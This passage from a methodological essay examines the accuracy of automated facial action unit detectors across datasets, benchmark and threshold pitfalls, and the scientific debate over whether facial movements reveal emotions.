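Totals can also rank people correctly when they are wrong about each person. Suppose that the detector in the example has the same error rates for everyone. It catches 70% of the frames that contain the unit and wrongly flags 8.75% of the rest, so

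share flagged = 0.0875 + 0.6125 × true share

Someone who actually shows the unit 50% of the time scores 39%, and someone who shows it 5% of the time scores 12%. People stay in the right order, but the differences between them shrink by almost two fifths. If recordings are long enough for chance errors to average out, this detector's ICC is 0.89 by the formula given earlier. The exact match with the 2015 result is a coincidence, since the 12 units in that study had different base rates and error rates. Still, the example shows that a detector with an MCC of about 0.6 can also have an ICC of 0.89.

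Most psychological studies use totals, for example to ask whether one group smiles more than another or whether people who frown more also report more pain. If the software's totals correlate at 0.89 with the true ones and its errors are unrelated to anything else in the study, a true correlation of 0.30 between smiling and popularity would appear as about 0.27. Recruiting about a quarter more participants would make up for the lost statistical power, and coding the extra video would cost almost nothing. This seems to me the best argument for automation, because many studies are limited more by coders' time than by the supply of participants.

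This cancellation doesn't help studies of timing, where each misplaced frame matters. Human coders are not a strong alternative here, since Cohn and colleagues noted in 1999 that coders generally agree poorly on exactly when a movement changes.

### Errors that do not cancel

The argument from totals fails when the software's errors differ between people. Suppose two groups each show an action unit in 200 of 1,000 frames. The software wrongly detects it in 70 frames in each group, but correctly detects 80% of the frames that show it in group A and only 50% in group B. It therefore reports 230 frames for group A and 170 for group B, although the true totals are equal.

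| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Frames with the unit | 200 | 200 |
| Detected | 160 | 100 |
| False alarms | 70 | 70 |
| Software's total | 23% | 17% |

A researcher would conclude that group A shows the movement about a third more often, when the groups do not differ. More participants would only make the false result look more certain. The usual checks might not reveal the problem, because across both groups the software's overall rate is exactly right at 20%, and the MCC is 0.56.

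Such a gap could easily arise if one group's movements are fainter. In the GFT conversations, where coders graded the intensity of five units, 42% of the graded frames were at level A and 39% at level B. Many movements are therefore close to the limit of what a detector can pick up, so it could miss a large share of them in people who move their faces slightly less.

Permanent features of a face cause another kind of lasting error. In an example from Girard and colleagues, a general-purpose detector may score someone with naturally upturned eyebrows as showing AU1 all the time. A longer recording doesn't help, because the same mistake recurs in every frame.

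### FaceReader 7, unit by unit

Both patterns appear in the 2019 test of FaceReader 7. In that test, 80 white adults with an average age of about 23 copied reference pictures of six emotions. They practised in front of a mirror and repeated an expression until it was satisfactory. The lighting was even and the faces pointed at the camera, so the researchers think their results are probably an upper bound.

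The table shows how many of the 480 clips the coders and the program marked for each unit.

| Unit | Coders | FaceReader | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AU25, lips part | 317 | 341 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| AU1, inner brow raiser | 230 | 207 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| AU9, nose wrinkler | 89 | 70 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| AU4, brow lowerer | 265 | 248 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| AU2, outer brow raiser | 178 | 141 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
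| AU5, upper lid raiser | 163 | 229 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| AU7, lid tightener | 251 | 249 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| AU10, upper lip raiser | 88 | 121 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| AU6, cheek raiser | 123 | 154 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| AU17, chin raiser | 127 | 143 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| AU12, lip corner puller | 96 | 202 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| AU24, lip pressor | 64 | 170 | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| AU26, jaw drop | 235 | 184 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
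| AU27, mouth stretch | 20 | 25 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| AU15, lip corner depressor | 38 | 99 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| AU23, lip tightener | 36 | 151 | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| AU20, lip stretcher | 26 | 66 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| AU18, lip pucker | 9 | 38 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| AU14, dimpler | 21 | 31 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| AU43, eyes closed | 1 | 355 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

For AU7 the totals are almost identical, at 251 and 249, because the program's misses and false alarms nearly balanced, but it was wrong about one clip in four. For AU12 nearly all the errors were false alarms. The program found almost every smile that the coders had marked, but it also marked more than a hundred other clips.

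Some of these false alarms may come from how the program was compared with the coders. The coders graded a single still from the peak of each expression, while the researchers took the program's highest score from anywhere in the clip. A real movement before or after the still could therefore count as a false alarm. AU43 is the extreme case, probably because of ordinary blinks. Without that unit, the average F1 rises from 0.63 to 0.66.

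Eleven units exceeded an F1 of 0.70, a threshold the researchers took from the FACS certification test. AU12 probably doesn't belong among them. If the coders marked it in only 96 clips, at most 96 of the program's 202 detections can be correct, which limits precision to 0.48 and F1 to 0.64. The published precision figures for AU23 and AU24 are also too high to fit the counts.

The program was less successful at measuring the strength of movements. Its scores had at least a fair correlation with the coders' grades for only seven of the 17 units that varied enough to test. In the happy clips, the correlation for AU12 was 0.08. Almost everyone in those clips smiled broadly, which left little variation to measure, so the program could have detected the smiles and still had a low correlation. But the result doesn't support using the program to compare the strength of broad smiles.

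FaceReader 7 could adjust its emotion labels for a person's resting face, but not its action unit scores. Permanent facial features could still distort the totals for individual people.

### How recent studies check the software

Recent comparisons between current software and certified coders seem scarce. In *FaceReader*, a white paper on version 9 of its program, Noldus reports a test on 213 images of 22 models, again with posed emotional expressions. *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences* (2025) cites earlier validation studies as evidence that such software is reliable enough, but warns that flaws in the program may have affected the results. The researchers used the software to measure visible facial changes and did not assume that these revealed what people felt.

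Software could also do just part of the coding. People would code a sample of the footage, and software would code the rest, but only for the action units on which it had agreed well with the human coders. In the earlier example of 100 people, coding 5% of the video by hand would cut the hand coding from 1,000 hours to about 50. The sample would have to include enough people from every group being compared, and the researchers would have to check the software's misses and false alarms separately for each group.

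## The case that benchmark scores overstate accuracy on new recordings

Nearly all published scores for action unit detection come from testing a program on recordings from the same study as its training data. The people in the test recordings are usually new to the program, but the room, cameras and coding team are the same. Sceptics argue that such tests overstate how well a program will do on anyone else's recordings, and that they can't be used to rank programs reliably.

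Most of these sceptics build detectors themselves. Jeffrey Cohn, for instance, co-wrote the favourable 2015 study of unscripted conversation and later several of the most critical papers.

### How scores change with the choice of test subjects

Hinduja and colleagues measured how much F1 varies when only the people in the test change. They randomly divided the people in BP4D+ into three groups, trained a detector on two and tested it on the third, rotating until they had tested on every group. They did this with four random divisions, for a total of 12 tests, always using a decision threshold of 0.5. The table gives the lowest and highest results for six of the twelve action units, using the ResNet50 network.

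| Unit | Base rate in the test group | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AU24, lip pressor | 2.6% to 5.5% | 0.10 to 0.32 | 0.81 to 0.92 |
| AU4, brow lowerer | 2.8% to 8.7% | 0.26 to 0.43 | 0.77 to 0.84 |
| AU1, inner brow raiser | 6.5% to 12.2% | 0.34 to 0.53 | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| AU15, lip corner depressor | 8.5% to 12.1% | 0.35 to 0.50 | 0.81 to 0.88 |
| AU6, cheek raiser | 45% to 54% | 0.84 to 0.88 | 0.92 to 0.94 |
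| AU12, lip corner puller | 53% to 63% | 0.87 to 0.92 | 0.93 to 0.95 |

Scores for rare units vary the most, partly because the units' base rates differ so much between groups. A detector that caught 30% of the frames with AU24 and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would have an F1 of 0.19 at a base rate of 2.6% and 0.28 at 5.5%. The rest of the variation probably arises because only a few people in each group show the movement often. Scores for the same units were also unstable with two other networks, so the choice of network isn't the main cause.

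For each action unit, Hinduja and colleagues multiplied the standard deviation of F1 by 1.96 to get a margin that should contain about 95% of results. The margin was ±0.16 for AU24 and ±0.02 for AU6, and averaged ±0.065 across the twelve units. They then listed 17 methods published from 2021 to 2026, with average F1 scores between 0.627 and 0.668. Because this range is narrower than the average margin of 0.065, they concluded that much of the ranking could be noise. They accept that the earlier rise from the mid-0.50s was genuine.

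I think this conclusion goes further than the numbers allow. The 0.065 is an average of twelve separate margins, but each published score is itself an average over twelve units, and an average is steadier than its parts. If the errors on different units were independent, the margin for the average score would be

1.96 × √(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ₁₂²) / 12 ≈ 0.023

where each σ is one unit's standard deviation. The margin would reach 0.065 only if all twelve units rose and fell together. The true value is probably somewhere between, because a group of unexpressive people would have low base rates for several units at once.

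The margins also describe a test on one group, while papers usually report the average over all three. If the three results were independent, averaging them would cut the margin to between 0.013 and 0.038. The reduction could be larger because the three tests together cover everyone in the dataset exactly once. When Hinduja and colleagues used five smaller groups, their average margin rose to 0.099, even though a score averaged over all five would still cover the same people.

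When researchers compare two methods on the same groups, the methods' scores also share much of the noise. If one group is hard to code, both methods score lower on it, and the difference between them may hardly change. To judge whether one method beats another, a reader needs to know how much that difference varies across groups, which Hinduja and colleagues did not report.

The scores of the 17 listed methods don't look like pure noise either. Their average rises every year, from 0.638 for the three methods from 2021 to 0.656 for the seven from 2024. Selective publication might produce this trend, since a new method usually has to beat the old ones to be published, but real progress is at least as likely. The list may also mix scores from two datasets, BP4D and BP4D+. *Bidirectional Learning of Facial Action Units and Expressions via Structured Semantic Mapping* (Li, Zhang and colleagues,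 2026) gives identical scores for KSRL, MDHR, CLEF and AUFormer, but reports them for BP4D, not BP4D+.

The warning does hold for single action units and for small gains. An improvement of 0.05 on AU24 from one split of the data is very weak evidence, and an average gain of 0.01 needs repeated tests before anyone relies on it. The more serious problem is that reshuffling the same people doesn't measure accuracy on different people in a different room.

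### Training on four datasets and testing on a fifth

Hinduja and colleagues also trained a detector on four of the five common datasets and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each dataset had been the test set once. They used no data from the test dataset to train the detector or choose its threshold, which stayed at 0.5. To prepare the network for unfamiliar footage, they perturbed its internal features during training to imitate a change in recording conditions.

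The table shows their results averaged over the units available in each dataset. For comparison, it includes the F1 of a rule that marks every unit as present in every frame.

| Test dataset | Units | Detector's F1 | F1 of "always present" | Detector's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP4D | 12 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| BP4D+ | 12 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| DISFA | 7 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| GFT | 12 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
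| UNBC | 5 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.80 |

The results for BP4D and BP4D+ are less reassuring than they look, because neither dataset was really unfamiliar. Overlapping teams recorded them, and each was in the training data when the other was the test. On BP4D+, a ResNet50 detector trained on other people in the dataset averaged an F1 of 0.60, only slightly above the 0.57 of the detector trained without it.

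GFT is a harder test, and a more relevant one for psychologists, because it shows people in ordinary conversation. On GFT, the detector's average F1 was slightly lower than that of a rule that uses no information from the face. Its AUC of 0.71 was still well above chance, and it did well on AU6 and AU12, with F1 scores of 0.74 and 0.77, but its results on most of the other units were poor.

Scores differ most between datasets for AU10, the upper lip raiser. Its F1 was 0.885 on BP4D+, 0.53 on GFT and 0.036 on UNBC, the recordings of people with shoulder pain. Its AUC fell much less, from 0.91 on BP4D+ to 0.78 on UNBC.

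Other units followed the same pattern. Compared with the detector's scores on the datasets it had trained on, F1 fell by an average of 0.19 across the twelve units and AUC by only 0.03. To check that the changes weren't due to a few unusual people, Hinduja and colleagues resampled the people in each dataset 1,000 times. For AU6, AU7, AU10 and AU17, the change in F1 was statistically significant on every dataset where coders had scored the unit. They don't specify whether the comparison scores came from the training frames. If those scores did, part of the fall is ordinary overfitting. They also tested only one detector this way, so another design might do better or worse.

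### Why thresholds fail on new data

AU10's F1 score fell mostly because its base rate is 64.8% in BP4D+ but only 1.1% in UNBC. A detector that catches 90% of the frames with AU10 and wrongly flags 25% of the frames without it would have an F1 of 0.88 on BP4D+, almost exactly the real score. In 1,000 UNBC frames, of which only 11 show AU10, the same detector would catch ten of the 11 and wrongly flag 247 others, for an F1 of about 0.07. The real score was 0.036, so the detector was also worse at recognising the movement in UNBC, as the lower AUC confirms.

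AUC falls less because it depends only on the order of the scores, not on the base rate or a threshold. If dim lighting lowered every score by 0.3, the order and the AUC would stay the same, but the scores for many true movements would drop below the threshold, and the system would miss those movements.

The threshold of 0.5 suits the mix of frames in the training data. If a detector's score is a well-calibrated probability, Bayes' theorem gives the correction for a new base rate:

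new odds = old odds × [q / (1 − q)] ÷ [p / (1 − p)]

where p is the base rate in training and q is the base rate in the new recordings. Take a detector that trained on data where AU10 was present half the time. A score of 0.5 then means that the frame offers no evidence either way. In recordings with a base rate of 1.1%, the probability that such a frame shows AU10 is just 1.1%. A score would have to reach about 0.99 before the movement was more likely present than absent.

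This correction assumes that the movement looks the same in both sets of recordings. It also requires the base rate in the new recordings, which is often what the researcher wants to measure. Someone therefore has to code part of the new footage by hand, or at least make a good guess at the rate.

A well-chosen threshold can't make up for weak ranking when an action unit is rare. If the scores for frames with and without AU10 followed two bell curves of equal width, the highest possible F1 would be about 0.11 with an AUC of 0.78 and a base rate of 1.1%. That is three times the actual F1 but still too low for most purposes.

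Threshold failure weakens the argument that errors cancel in totals. In the AU10 example, the detector would report the movement in 26% of UNBC frames when the true figure is 1.1%. The totals would be meaningless as measurements, though they might still rank people in roughly the right order if the software's error rates were the same for everyone. A comparison between two studies with different recordings could show more of the movement in the study that actually had less.

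The detector also failed on AU14, the dimpler, but a change in base rate can't explain why, since AU14 was present in 53% of GFT frames, close to its base rates in BP4D and BP4D+. The detector's F1 was 0.08, which implies that it caught only about 5% of the frames with AU14. Flagging every frame would have given an F1 of 0.69. With an AUC of 0.55, the detector barely distinguished frames with AU14 from frames without it, so a different threshold would not have helped much. Unreliable labels may be part of the cause, since trained coders also have trouble agreeing on AU14.

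Base rates also affect comparisons within a single dataset. In *Impact of Action Unit Occurrence Patterns on Detection*, Hinduja, Canavan and Aathreya (2020) compared published F1 scores with how often each unit occurs. For methods tested on BP4D, the average correlation between the two was about 0.92, and marking every unit as present gave the same pattern of high and low scores. In their own tests of two networks, the correlation with base rate was 0.98 and 0.95 for F1, but only 0.58 and 0.64 for AUC. Some of this correlation reflects real skill, because common units supply more training examples, but most of the difference in F1 between units seems to reflect how common they are.

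Hinduja, Nourivandi and colleagues (2024), in *Time to retire F1-binary score for action unit detection*, argued that the field should stop using F1 for this reason. But dropping it entirely would lose information, since an AUC of 0.78 for AU10 doesn't show that nearly all of the detector's flags on UNBC would be wrong. The 2026 recommendation to report both measures, along with how the researchers chose the threshold, seems better.

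### Earlier tests and ready-made programs

Other detectors also lose accuracy on unfamiliar datasets. In *Cross-domain AU Detection*, Onal Ertugrul, Cohn and colleagues (2019) trained detectors on GFT or on an expanded version of BP4D+ and tested each on the other dataset. Accuracy fell in both directions, often below the level they thought behavioural research needs. The falls were larger for GFT, and larger for older "shallow" methods than for deep networks.

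Onal Ertugrul, Cohn and colleagues (2020) added the DISFA and UNBC datasets in a follow-up, *Crossing Domains for AU Coding*. Accuracy again fell in most cases, though this time there were exceptions and deep networks had only a slight advantage. The four datasets differ in people, situation, head angle, video resolution and base rates, so it is hard to tell which difference lowers accuracy.

They also covered small areas of the image and recorded how the output changed, to see which parts of the face the detectors relied on. The detectors' output depended more specifically on the area where the movement occurs when the data was familiar than when it was unfamiliar. A detector for AU4, for example, should respond mainly to the brows. If covering the cheek changes its output as much as covering the brows does, it is probably using something other than the movement.

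In *Beyond Overfitting*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave a detector a small extra classifier that predicts which dataset an image came from, then removed the detector's internal features that helped most with that prediction. This raised accuracy in all eight transfers they tried among BP4D, BP4D+, DISFA and GFT, which suggests that ordinary detectors rely on features specific to their training recordings.

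Many researchers use a ready-made program instead of training a detector. *Assessing Automated Facial Action Unit Detection Systems* tested OpenFace, AFAR and FaceReader 7 on 30 YouTube clips, videos of nine young adults posing emotions, and the GFT conversations. The table gives the average AUC with default settings.

| Program | YouTube | Posed emotions | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFace | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
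| AFAR | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| FaceReader 7 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

The researchers took the results as evidence that such programs generalise, because all three did better than chance. Their statistical test can't support this, since they compared AUC values such as 0.72 with 50 instead of 0.5. Most of the averages are far enough above 0.5 that the conclusion still holds, but FaceReader's average on the conversations is borderline.

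OpenFace's result on the posed videos may also be too high, because those videos come from an extension of DISFA, which was part of OpenFace's training data.

FaceReader's low scores are puzzling, because the same version exceeded an F1 of 0.70 on eleven units when young adults copied pictures of expressions. On the conversations, its AUC was between 0.50 and 0.52 for eight of the 14 units. A program can produce such an AUC by giving almost every frame the same score, perhaps zero. The researchers noted that version 7 was already out of date, and their results may reflect how that version handles certain footage more than how the product performs in general.

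Scores differ widely between action units, which the averages don't show. The table compares the three programs on GFT with the ResNet50 detector trained on the other four datasets.

| Unit | OpenFace | AFAR | FaceReader 7 | ResNet50 detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AU12, lip corner puller | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| AU6, cheek raiser | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| AU10, upper lip raiser | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
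| AU1, inner brow raiser | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| AU7, lid tightener | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| AU4, brow lowerer | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| AU2, outer brow raiser | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| AU15, lip corner depressor | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| AU17, chin raiser | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| AU14, dimpler | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AU23, lip tightener | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

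Four programs with different designs and training data have fairly similar strengths and weaknesses. All of them detect smiles in unfamiliar conversations, but none detects AU14 or AU23 well. Ready-made software is therefore more reliable for studying smiles than for studying tension around the mouth. Even for smiles, performance depends on the footage, since AFAR's AUC for AU12 was only 0.71 on the YouTube clips.

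The best settings also varied with the footage. By default, OpenFace adjusts its scores to each person's face over the course of a video. Switching this adjustment off raised its average AUC on the posed videos from 0.81 to 0.89, and its AUC for AU2 from 0.69 to 0.91. On the conversations, switching it off lowered the AUC for AU1 from 0.78 to 0.65. A researcher with new recordings would not know in advance which setting to use.

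### From BP4D to DISFA

Li and colleagues (2026) provide both a clear example of the problem and the best evidence that it is not inevitable. They trained three detectors using action unit labels from BP4D alone and tested them on DISFA. Two of the three also learned from DFEW, a collection of film clips labelled with emotions. One of those two, the full version, also linked each emotion to written descriptions of facial movements.

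Their headline comparison is uneven because it averages over 12 action units on BP4D but only five on DISFA (AU1, AU2, AU4, AU6 and AU12). The last column of this table gives a fairer comparison, using detectors of the same design trained on other people in DISFA.

| Detector | BP4D to BP4D, 12 units | BP4D to DISFA, 5 units | DISFA to DISFA, same 5 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action units only | 0.662 | 0.465 | 0.673 |
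| With film clips | 0.672 | 0.594 | – |
| With film clips and descriptions | 0.685 | 0.671 | 0.705 |

The detector that learned only action units scored 0.21 lower in F1 when it was trained on a different dataset from the one it was tested on, a drop about five times the gap between the best and worst of the 17 published methods. Its average F1 over the same five units was 0.669 within BP4D, so a reader who saw only that score would have expected much better results on DISFA.

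The full version's score fell by only 0.03, which is a large improvement if it holds up. The ResNet50 detector averaged 0.51 on the same five action units in DISFA after training on four datasets, although the two teams may have used different cut-offs for counting a movement as present. A poor transfer score therefore partly reflects how a particular detector was trained, and is not necessarily a limit of the technology.

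I would still be careful with the 0.671, because it comes from one pair of datasets, in one direction, with one random seed. Li and colleagues regard BP4D and DISFA as relatively similar, and the five units don't include AU14 or AU23. A test on GFT would be more informative.

### Smiles, dimples and learned combinations

Detectors can also learn which movements usually occur together. This helps on familiar data but can cause errors on other data. Hinduja and colleagues reported in 2020 that the most common combination of active units in BP4D was AU6, AU7, AU10, AU12 and AU14, found in 8,402 of about 147,000 frames. A detector that reports AU14 (the dimpler) whenever it detects a broad smile will therefore often be right on BP4D, even if it can't detect the dimpler itself.

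OpenFace and AFAR seem to have learned something like this. OpenFace's training data included BP4D, and AFAR was trained on an extended version of BP4D+. *Assessing Automated Facial Action Unit Detection Systems* compared the correlation between each pair of units in the software's output with the correlation in the human coding. OpenFace and AFAR both overstated the correlation of AU14 with each of AU6, AU10 and AU12 by more than 0.43. Both programs and FaceReader also overstated the correlation between AU1 and AU2 by more than 0.45. FaceReader made other errors, such as missing much of the real correlation between AU10 and AU12.

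Such errors matter most to researchers who study combinations of movements. Li and colleagues, for example, give their detector a description of contempt as AU12 with AU14. If a program adds AU14 to ordinary smiles, anyone who applies that rule to its output will find contempt in people who were only smiling.

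## The dispute over reading emotion from facial movement

When a program labels a face "confused" because it has detected AU4 and AU7, it infers a mental state from movement. Testing how accurately it detects movement cannot show whether that inference is correct. Psychologists were arguing about such inferences long before the software existed, but the makers of several automatic tools simply assumed that facial expressions and emotions are linked, as Tcherkassof and Dupré (2020) note in *The emotion–facial expression link*.

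### Three views of facial expression

Paul Ekman, who co-developed FACS, and Dacher Keltner, a psychologist at Berkeley, hold that some emotions have characteristic expressions that people everywhere share. According to this basic emotion theory, each of these emotions has a prototype, or typical set of movements. A particular angry face may add a movement to the prototype or lack one. In this theory, larger departures, such as smiling in anger, occur because people follow display rules (social conventions about which feelings to show), suppress their expressions, or use a local variant, much like a dialect.

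In a Huffington Post article, Keltner and a co-author cite an early experiment in which Ekman and Friesen filmed Japanese and American participants. Both groups made the same expressions in private but different ones in public, as the theory predicts if display rules apply mainly in company. Keltner and his co-author add that researchers have since published over 100 studies of spontaneous expressions.

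Supporters of the theory have proposed particular action units for each emotion. The table shows one set, which Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) list in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a review critical of such proposals.

| Emotion | Predicted action units |
|---|---|
| Anger | 4, 5, 7 and 23 |
| Disgust | 10 |
| Fear | 1, 2 and 5, or 5 and 20 |
| Happiness | 6 and 12 |
| Sadness | 1, 4, 11 and 15, or 1, 4, 15 and 17 |
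| Surprise | 1, 2, 5 and 26 |

These rules are sensitive to detection errors. Surprise differs from the first version of fear only by AU26, the jaw drop, and FaceReader 7 detected 60% of the jaw drops that human coders marked. A program that applied the rules literally would label surprise as fear whenever it missed a jaw drop. Researchers also disagree about the rules. Three of the published lists for sadness have only AU4 in common, a movement that also occurs in anger, fear and pain.

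Lisa Feldman Barrett, the review's first author, thinks that "anger" names many different episodes. An angry person may scowl, smile, laugh or keep still, depending on the situation. Barrett regards this variation as part of the emotion, whereas Ekman would often see interference with an underlying expression. The same movement can also accompany several emotions, or none. In *Context Reconsidered*, Barrett shows a close-up of a woman's face. Its apparent meaning changes once the reader learns that she is the tennis player Serena Williams, who has just beaten her sister at the 2008 US Open.

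In Alan Fridlund and Carlos Crivelli's behavioural ecology view, facial displays signal what people intend to do or what they want others to do. A smile may invite contact and a scowl may warn of an attack, whatever the person feels. Two studies of winning judo fighters support this view. Interacting with an audience predicted a smile with AU6 and AU12 better than the fighters' reported happiness did. Only eight of the 55 winners in the first study smiled this way, all during a social interaction, and 25 of 119 did so in the second. Crivelli and Fridlund also report that Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea interpret the supposed fear face as a threat.

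Another study found that Olympic medallists smiled on the podium when they faced the audience, but not while they waited behind the podium or turned towards a flag. Barrett and colleagues comment that the athletes were presumably still very happy when they were not smiling. Much of their argument depends on this assumption, but an athlete looking at a flag might well feel solemn for a moment.

The three views give different explanations for why an angry employee smiles at a manager. Ekman would say a display rule has masked the expression of anger. Barrett would say smiling is one thing people do when they are angry at work. Fridlund would say the smile signals that the employee wants to avoid a quarrel. All three would agree that a program that labels the employee "happy" is wrong.

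### How likely a scowl is to mean anger

Anyone who infers a feeling from a face has to reason backwards from the movement to its cause. Suppose people scowl in 30% of their angry moments and 10% of their other moments, and one moment in ten is angry. Out of 1,000 moments, 100 are angry, and people scowl in 30 of them. They also scowl in 90 of the other 900. Only 30 of the 120 scowls, or 25%, come from anger.

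This is true even though people scowl three times as often when they are angry. People aren't angry most of the time, so most scowls come from something else, such as concentration or bright sunlight. Knowing that someone isn't scowling also helps little. People are angry in 70 of the 880 moments without a scowl, or 8%, compared with 10% of all moments.

The same calculation is simpler in odds:

odds of anger after a scowl = odds of anger before × (scowl rate in anger ÷ scowl rate otherwise)

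Here the odds before are 1 to 9, and the scowl multiplies them by three, which gives 1 to 3.

Context can change every number in the formula. The rates in this table are invented, like those in the example.

| Situation | Moments that are angry | Scowl rate in anger | Scowl rate otherwise | Chance that a scowl means anger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 10% | 30% | 10% | 25% |
| Heated quarrel | 50% | 30% | 10% | 75% |
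| Difficult exam | 2% | 30% | 30% | 2% |
| Meeting where people hide anger | 10% | 5% | 10% | 5% |

In the quarrel, someone who scowls is probably angry, mainly because so many moments in a quarrel are angry. Knowing about the quarrel multiplies the odds of anger by nine, while seeing the scowl multiplies them by three. In the exam, people scowl equally often whether or not they are angry, so the scowl adds no information. In the meeting, a scowl lowers the odds of anger because angry people take care not to scowl. A program given only the face can't distinguish these situations and would have to give the same answer in all four.

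A diagram in the published version of Barrett and colleagues' review wrongly defines "positive predictive value" as the chance that an angry person scowls. This is easy to confuse with the term's actual meaning, which is the chance that a scowling person is angry.

### Four tests of the common view

Barrett and colleagues criticize what they call the common view, that each emotion has a distinctive facial configuration from which others can reliably infer it. This view resembles a simplified version of Ekman's theory, but they explain that their review is not a verdict on the theory itself. Two of them, Ralph Adolphs and Seth Pollak, include their own earlier experiments in this criticism because those experiments used only posed, stereotyped faces.

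According to the review, a facial configuration has to pass four tests before anyone can treat it as the sign of an emotion:

- Reliability: people make the configuration often when they have the emotion.
- Specificity: people rarely make it otherwise.
- Generalisability: both patterns hold across studies, situations and populations.
- Validity: there is independent evidence that the person really has the emotion.

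The first two correspond to the scowl rates in the example. For reliability, the reviewers count 70% to 90% as strong support for the common view, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak. The table gives their verdicts on several bodies of evidence. The adults come from the United States and other developed countries.

| Evidence | Reliability | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Adults' spontaneous movements in the laboratory | Weak | Unknown |
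| Adults' spontaneous movements in natural settings | Weak | Unknown |
| Adults' posed expressions | Weak to strong | Unknown |
| Babies and toddlers | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| People blind from birth | Unsupported to weak | Unsupported |
| Adults who pick a word for a face from a list | Moderate to strong | Unknown |
| Adults who name a face in their own words | Weak to moderate | Weak |

Across 76 studies with 4,487 participants, people made the facial configuration predicted for an emotion in an average of 22% of episodes of that emotion. The figure ranged from 11% to 35% for individual emotions. In one study, videographers recorded families at home for four days. Children scowled in only 16% of the situations that researchers classed as angry, and raised their voices in 42%.

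The reviewers' scale is debatable, because it comes from research on how people label photographs. Someone who picks one of six words at random will be right 17% of the time, so 22% would be a poor result for labelling. It is a more impressive result for producing an expression, because a particular combination of three or four facial movements would rarely appear by chance. Even so, an observer who waited for the predicted face would miss most episodes.

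Posed expressions match the predictions better than spontaneous ones do. Barrett thinks researchers encourage stereotypes when they give people a one-line prompt, such as the death of a cousin, and ask what face they would make. Her team therefore used photographs of professional actors, according to Northeastern University's *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements*.

The high scores for picking words from a list are also partly due to the method, because people can eliminate words that clearly don't fit or that they have already used for other faces. The same method produces agreement even when researchers invent both the emotion and its expression.

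Most studies of adults don't report how often people make the predicted face without feeling the emotion, so specificity remains largely unknown. The best figures in the review come from babies. In one study, researchers restrained one-year-olds' arms to make them angry. Only 24% made the predicted anger face, while 54% made the surprise face and 25% the joy face (some babies made more than one). When a masked stranger approached, 13% made the fear face and 37% the joy face. These results don't fit the common view well, but they depend on the researchers' guesses about what the babies felt, and some babies may have enjoyed the stranger.

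Reliability was weak both in laboratories and in natural settings, so evidence from either setting gives the common view little support. Barrett and colleagues found no study that had systematically measured spontaneous facial movements during emotional episodes in small, remote societies. Evidence for the common view includes a study quoted by Bownds (2020), in which 70% of the association between social contexts and expressions was preserved across 12 world regions, but a context such as a wedding does not measure what anyone there felt.

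People born blind can't learn expressions by watching others. In the 13 better-designed studies, published since 1980, they generally moved their faces much as sighted people did during emotional episodes, but neither group made the predicted configurations with more than weak reliability. A supporter of basic emotion theory could take the similarity between the groups as a sign of shared biology, though Barrett and colleagues note that blind people can also learn about expressions from conversation and direct instruction.

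Researchers have almost never tested the validity of reading emotion from facial movement, because they have no independent measure that identifies an emotion. Heart rate, sweating and brain activity don't show a consistent pattern for each emotion. In anger, for example, the skin's electrical conductance can rise, fall or stay the same. Most studies therefore rely on what participants report, what observers judge, or what the researchers expected a film clip or task to produce. If the emotion inferred from a face doesn't match one of these, either may be wrong.

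### Durán and Fernández-Dols' meta-analysis

The figure of 22% comes from an earlier version of *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021), a meta-analysis of the evidence for six emotions. In studies that used FACS and counted only complete expressions, the average co-occurrence of emotion and predicted expression was 0.13, or about one episode in eight. Including partial expressions and other coding systems raised it to 0.23. The average correlation between the intensities of the reported emotion and the predicted expression was 0.30.

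The link between emotion and facial movement was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise, and results varied between samples. Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that the six emotions "do not reliably co-occur with their predicted facial signal".

*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), a reply in the same journal, draws the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. It calls the association substantial, up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology and larger than 76% of the meta-analytic effects reported in personality and social psychology.

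Both sides can be right, because they use "reliably" in different senses. A correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that emotions and predicted expressions are connected, but it is much less useful for judging one person at one moment. If the intensities of expressions and feelings both followed bell curves, the stronger of two expressions would go with the stronger of two feelings about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The reply therefore offers little support for software that labels individuals' emotions.

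Measurement error probably hides part of the connection. The standard correction is

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(face reliability × report reliability)

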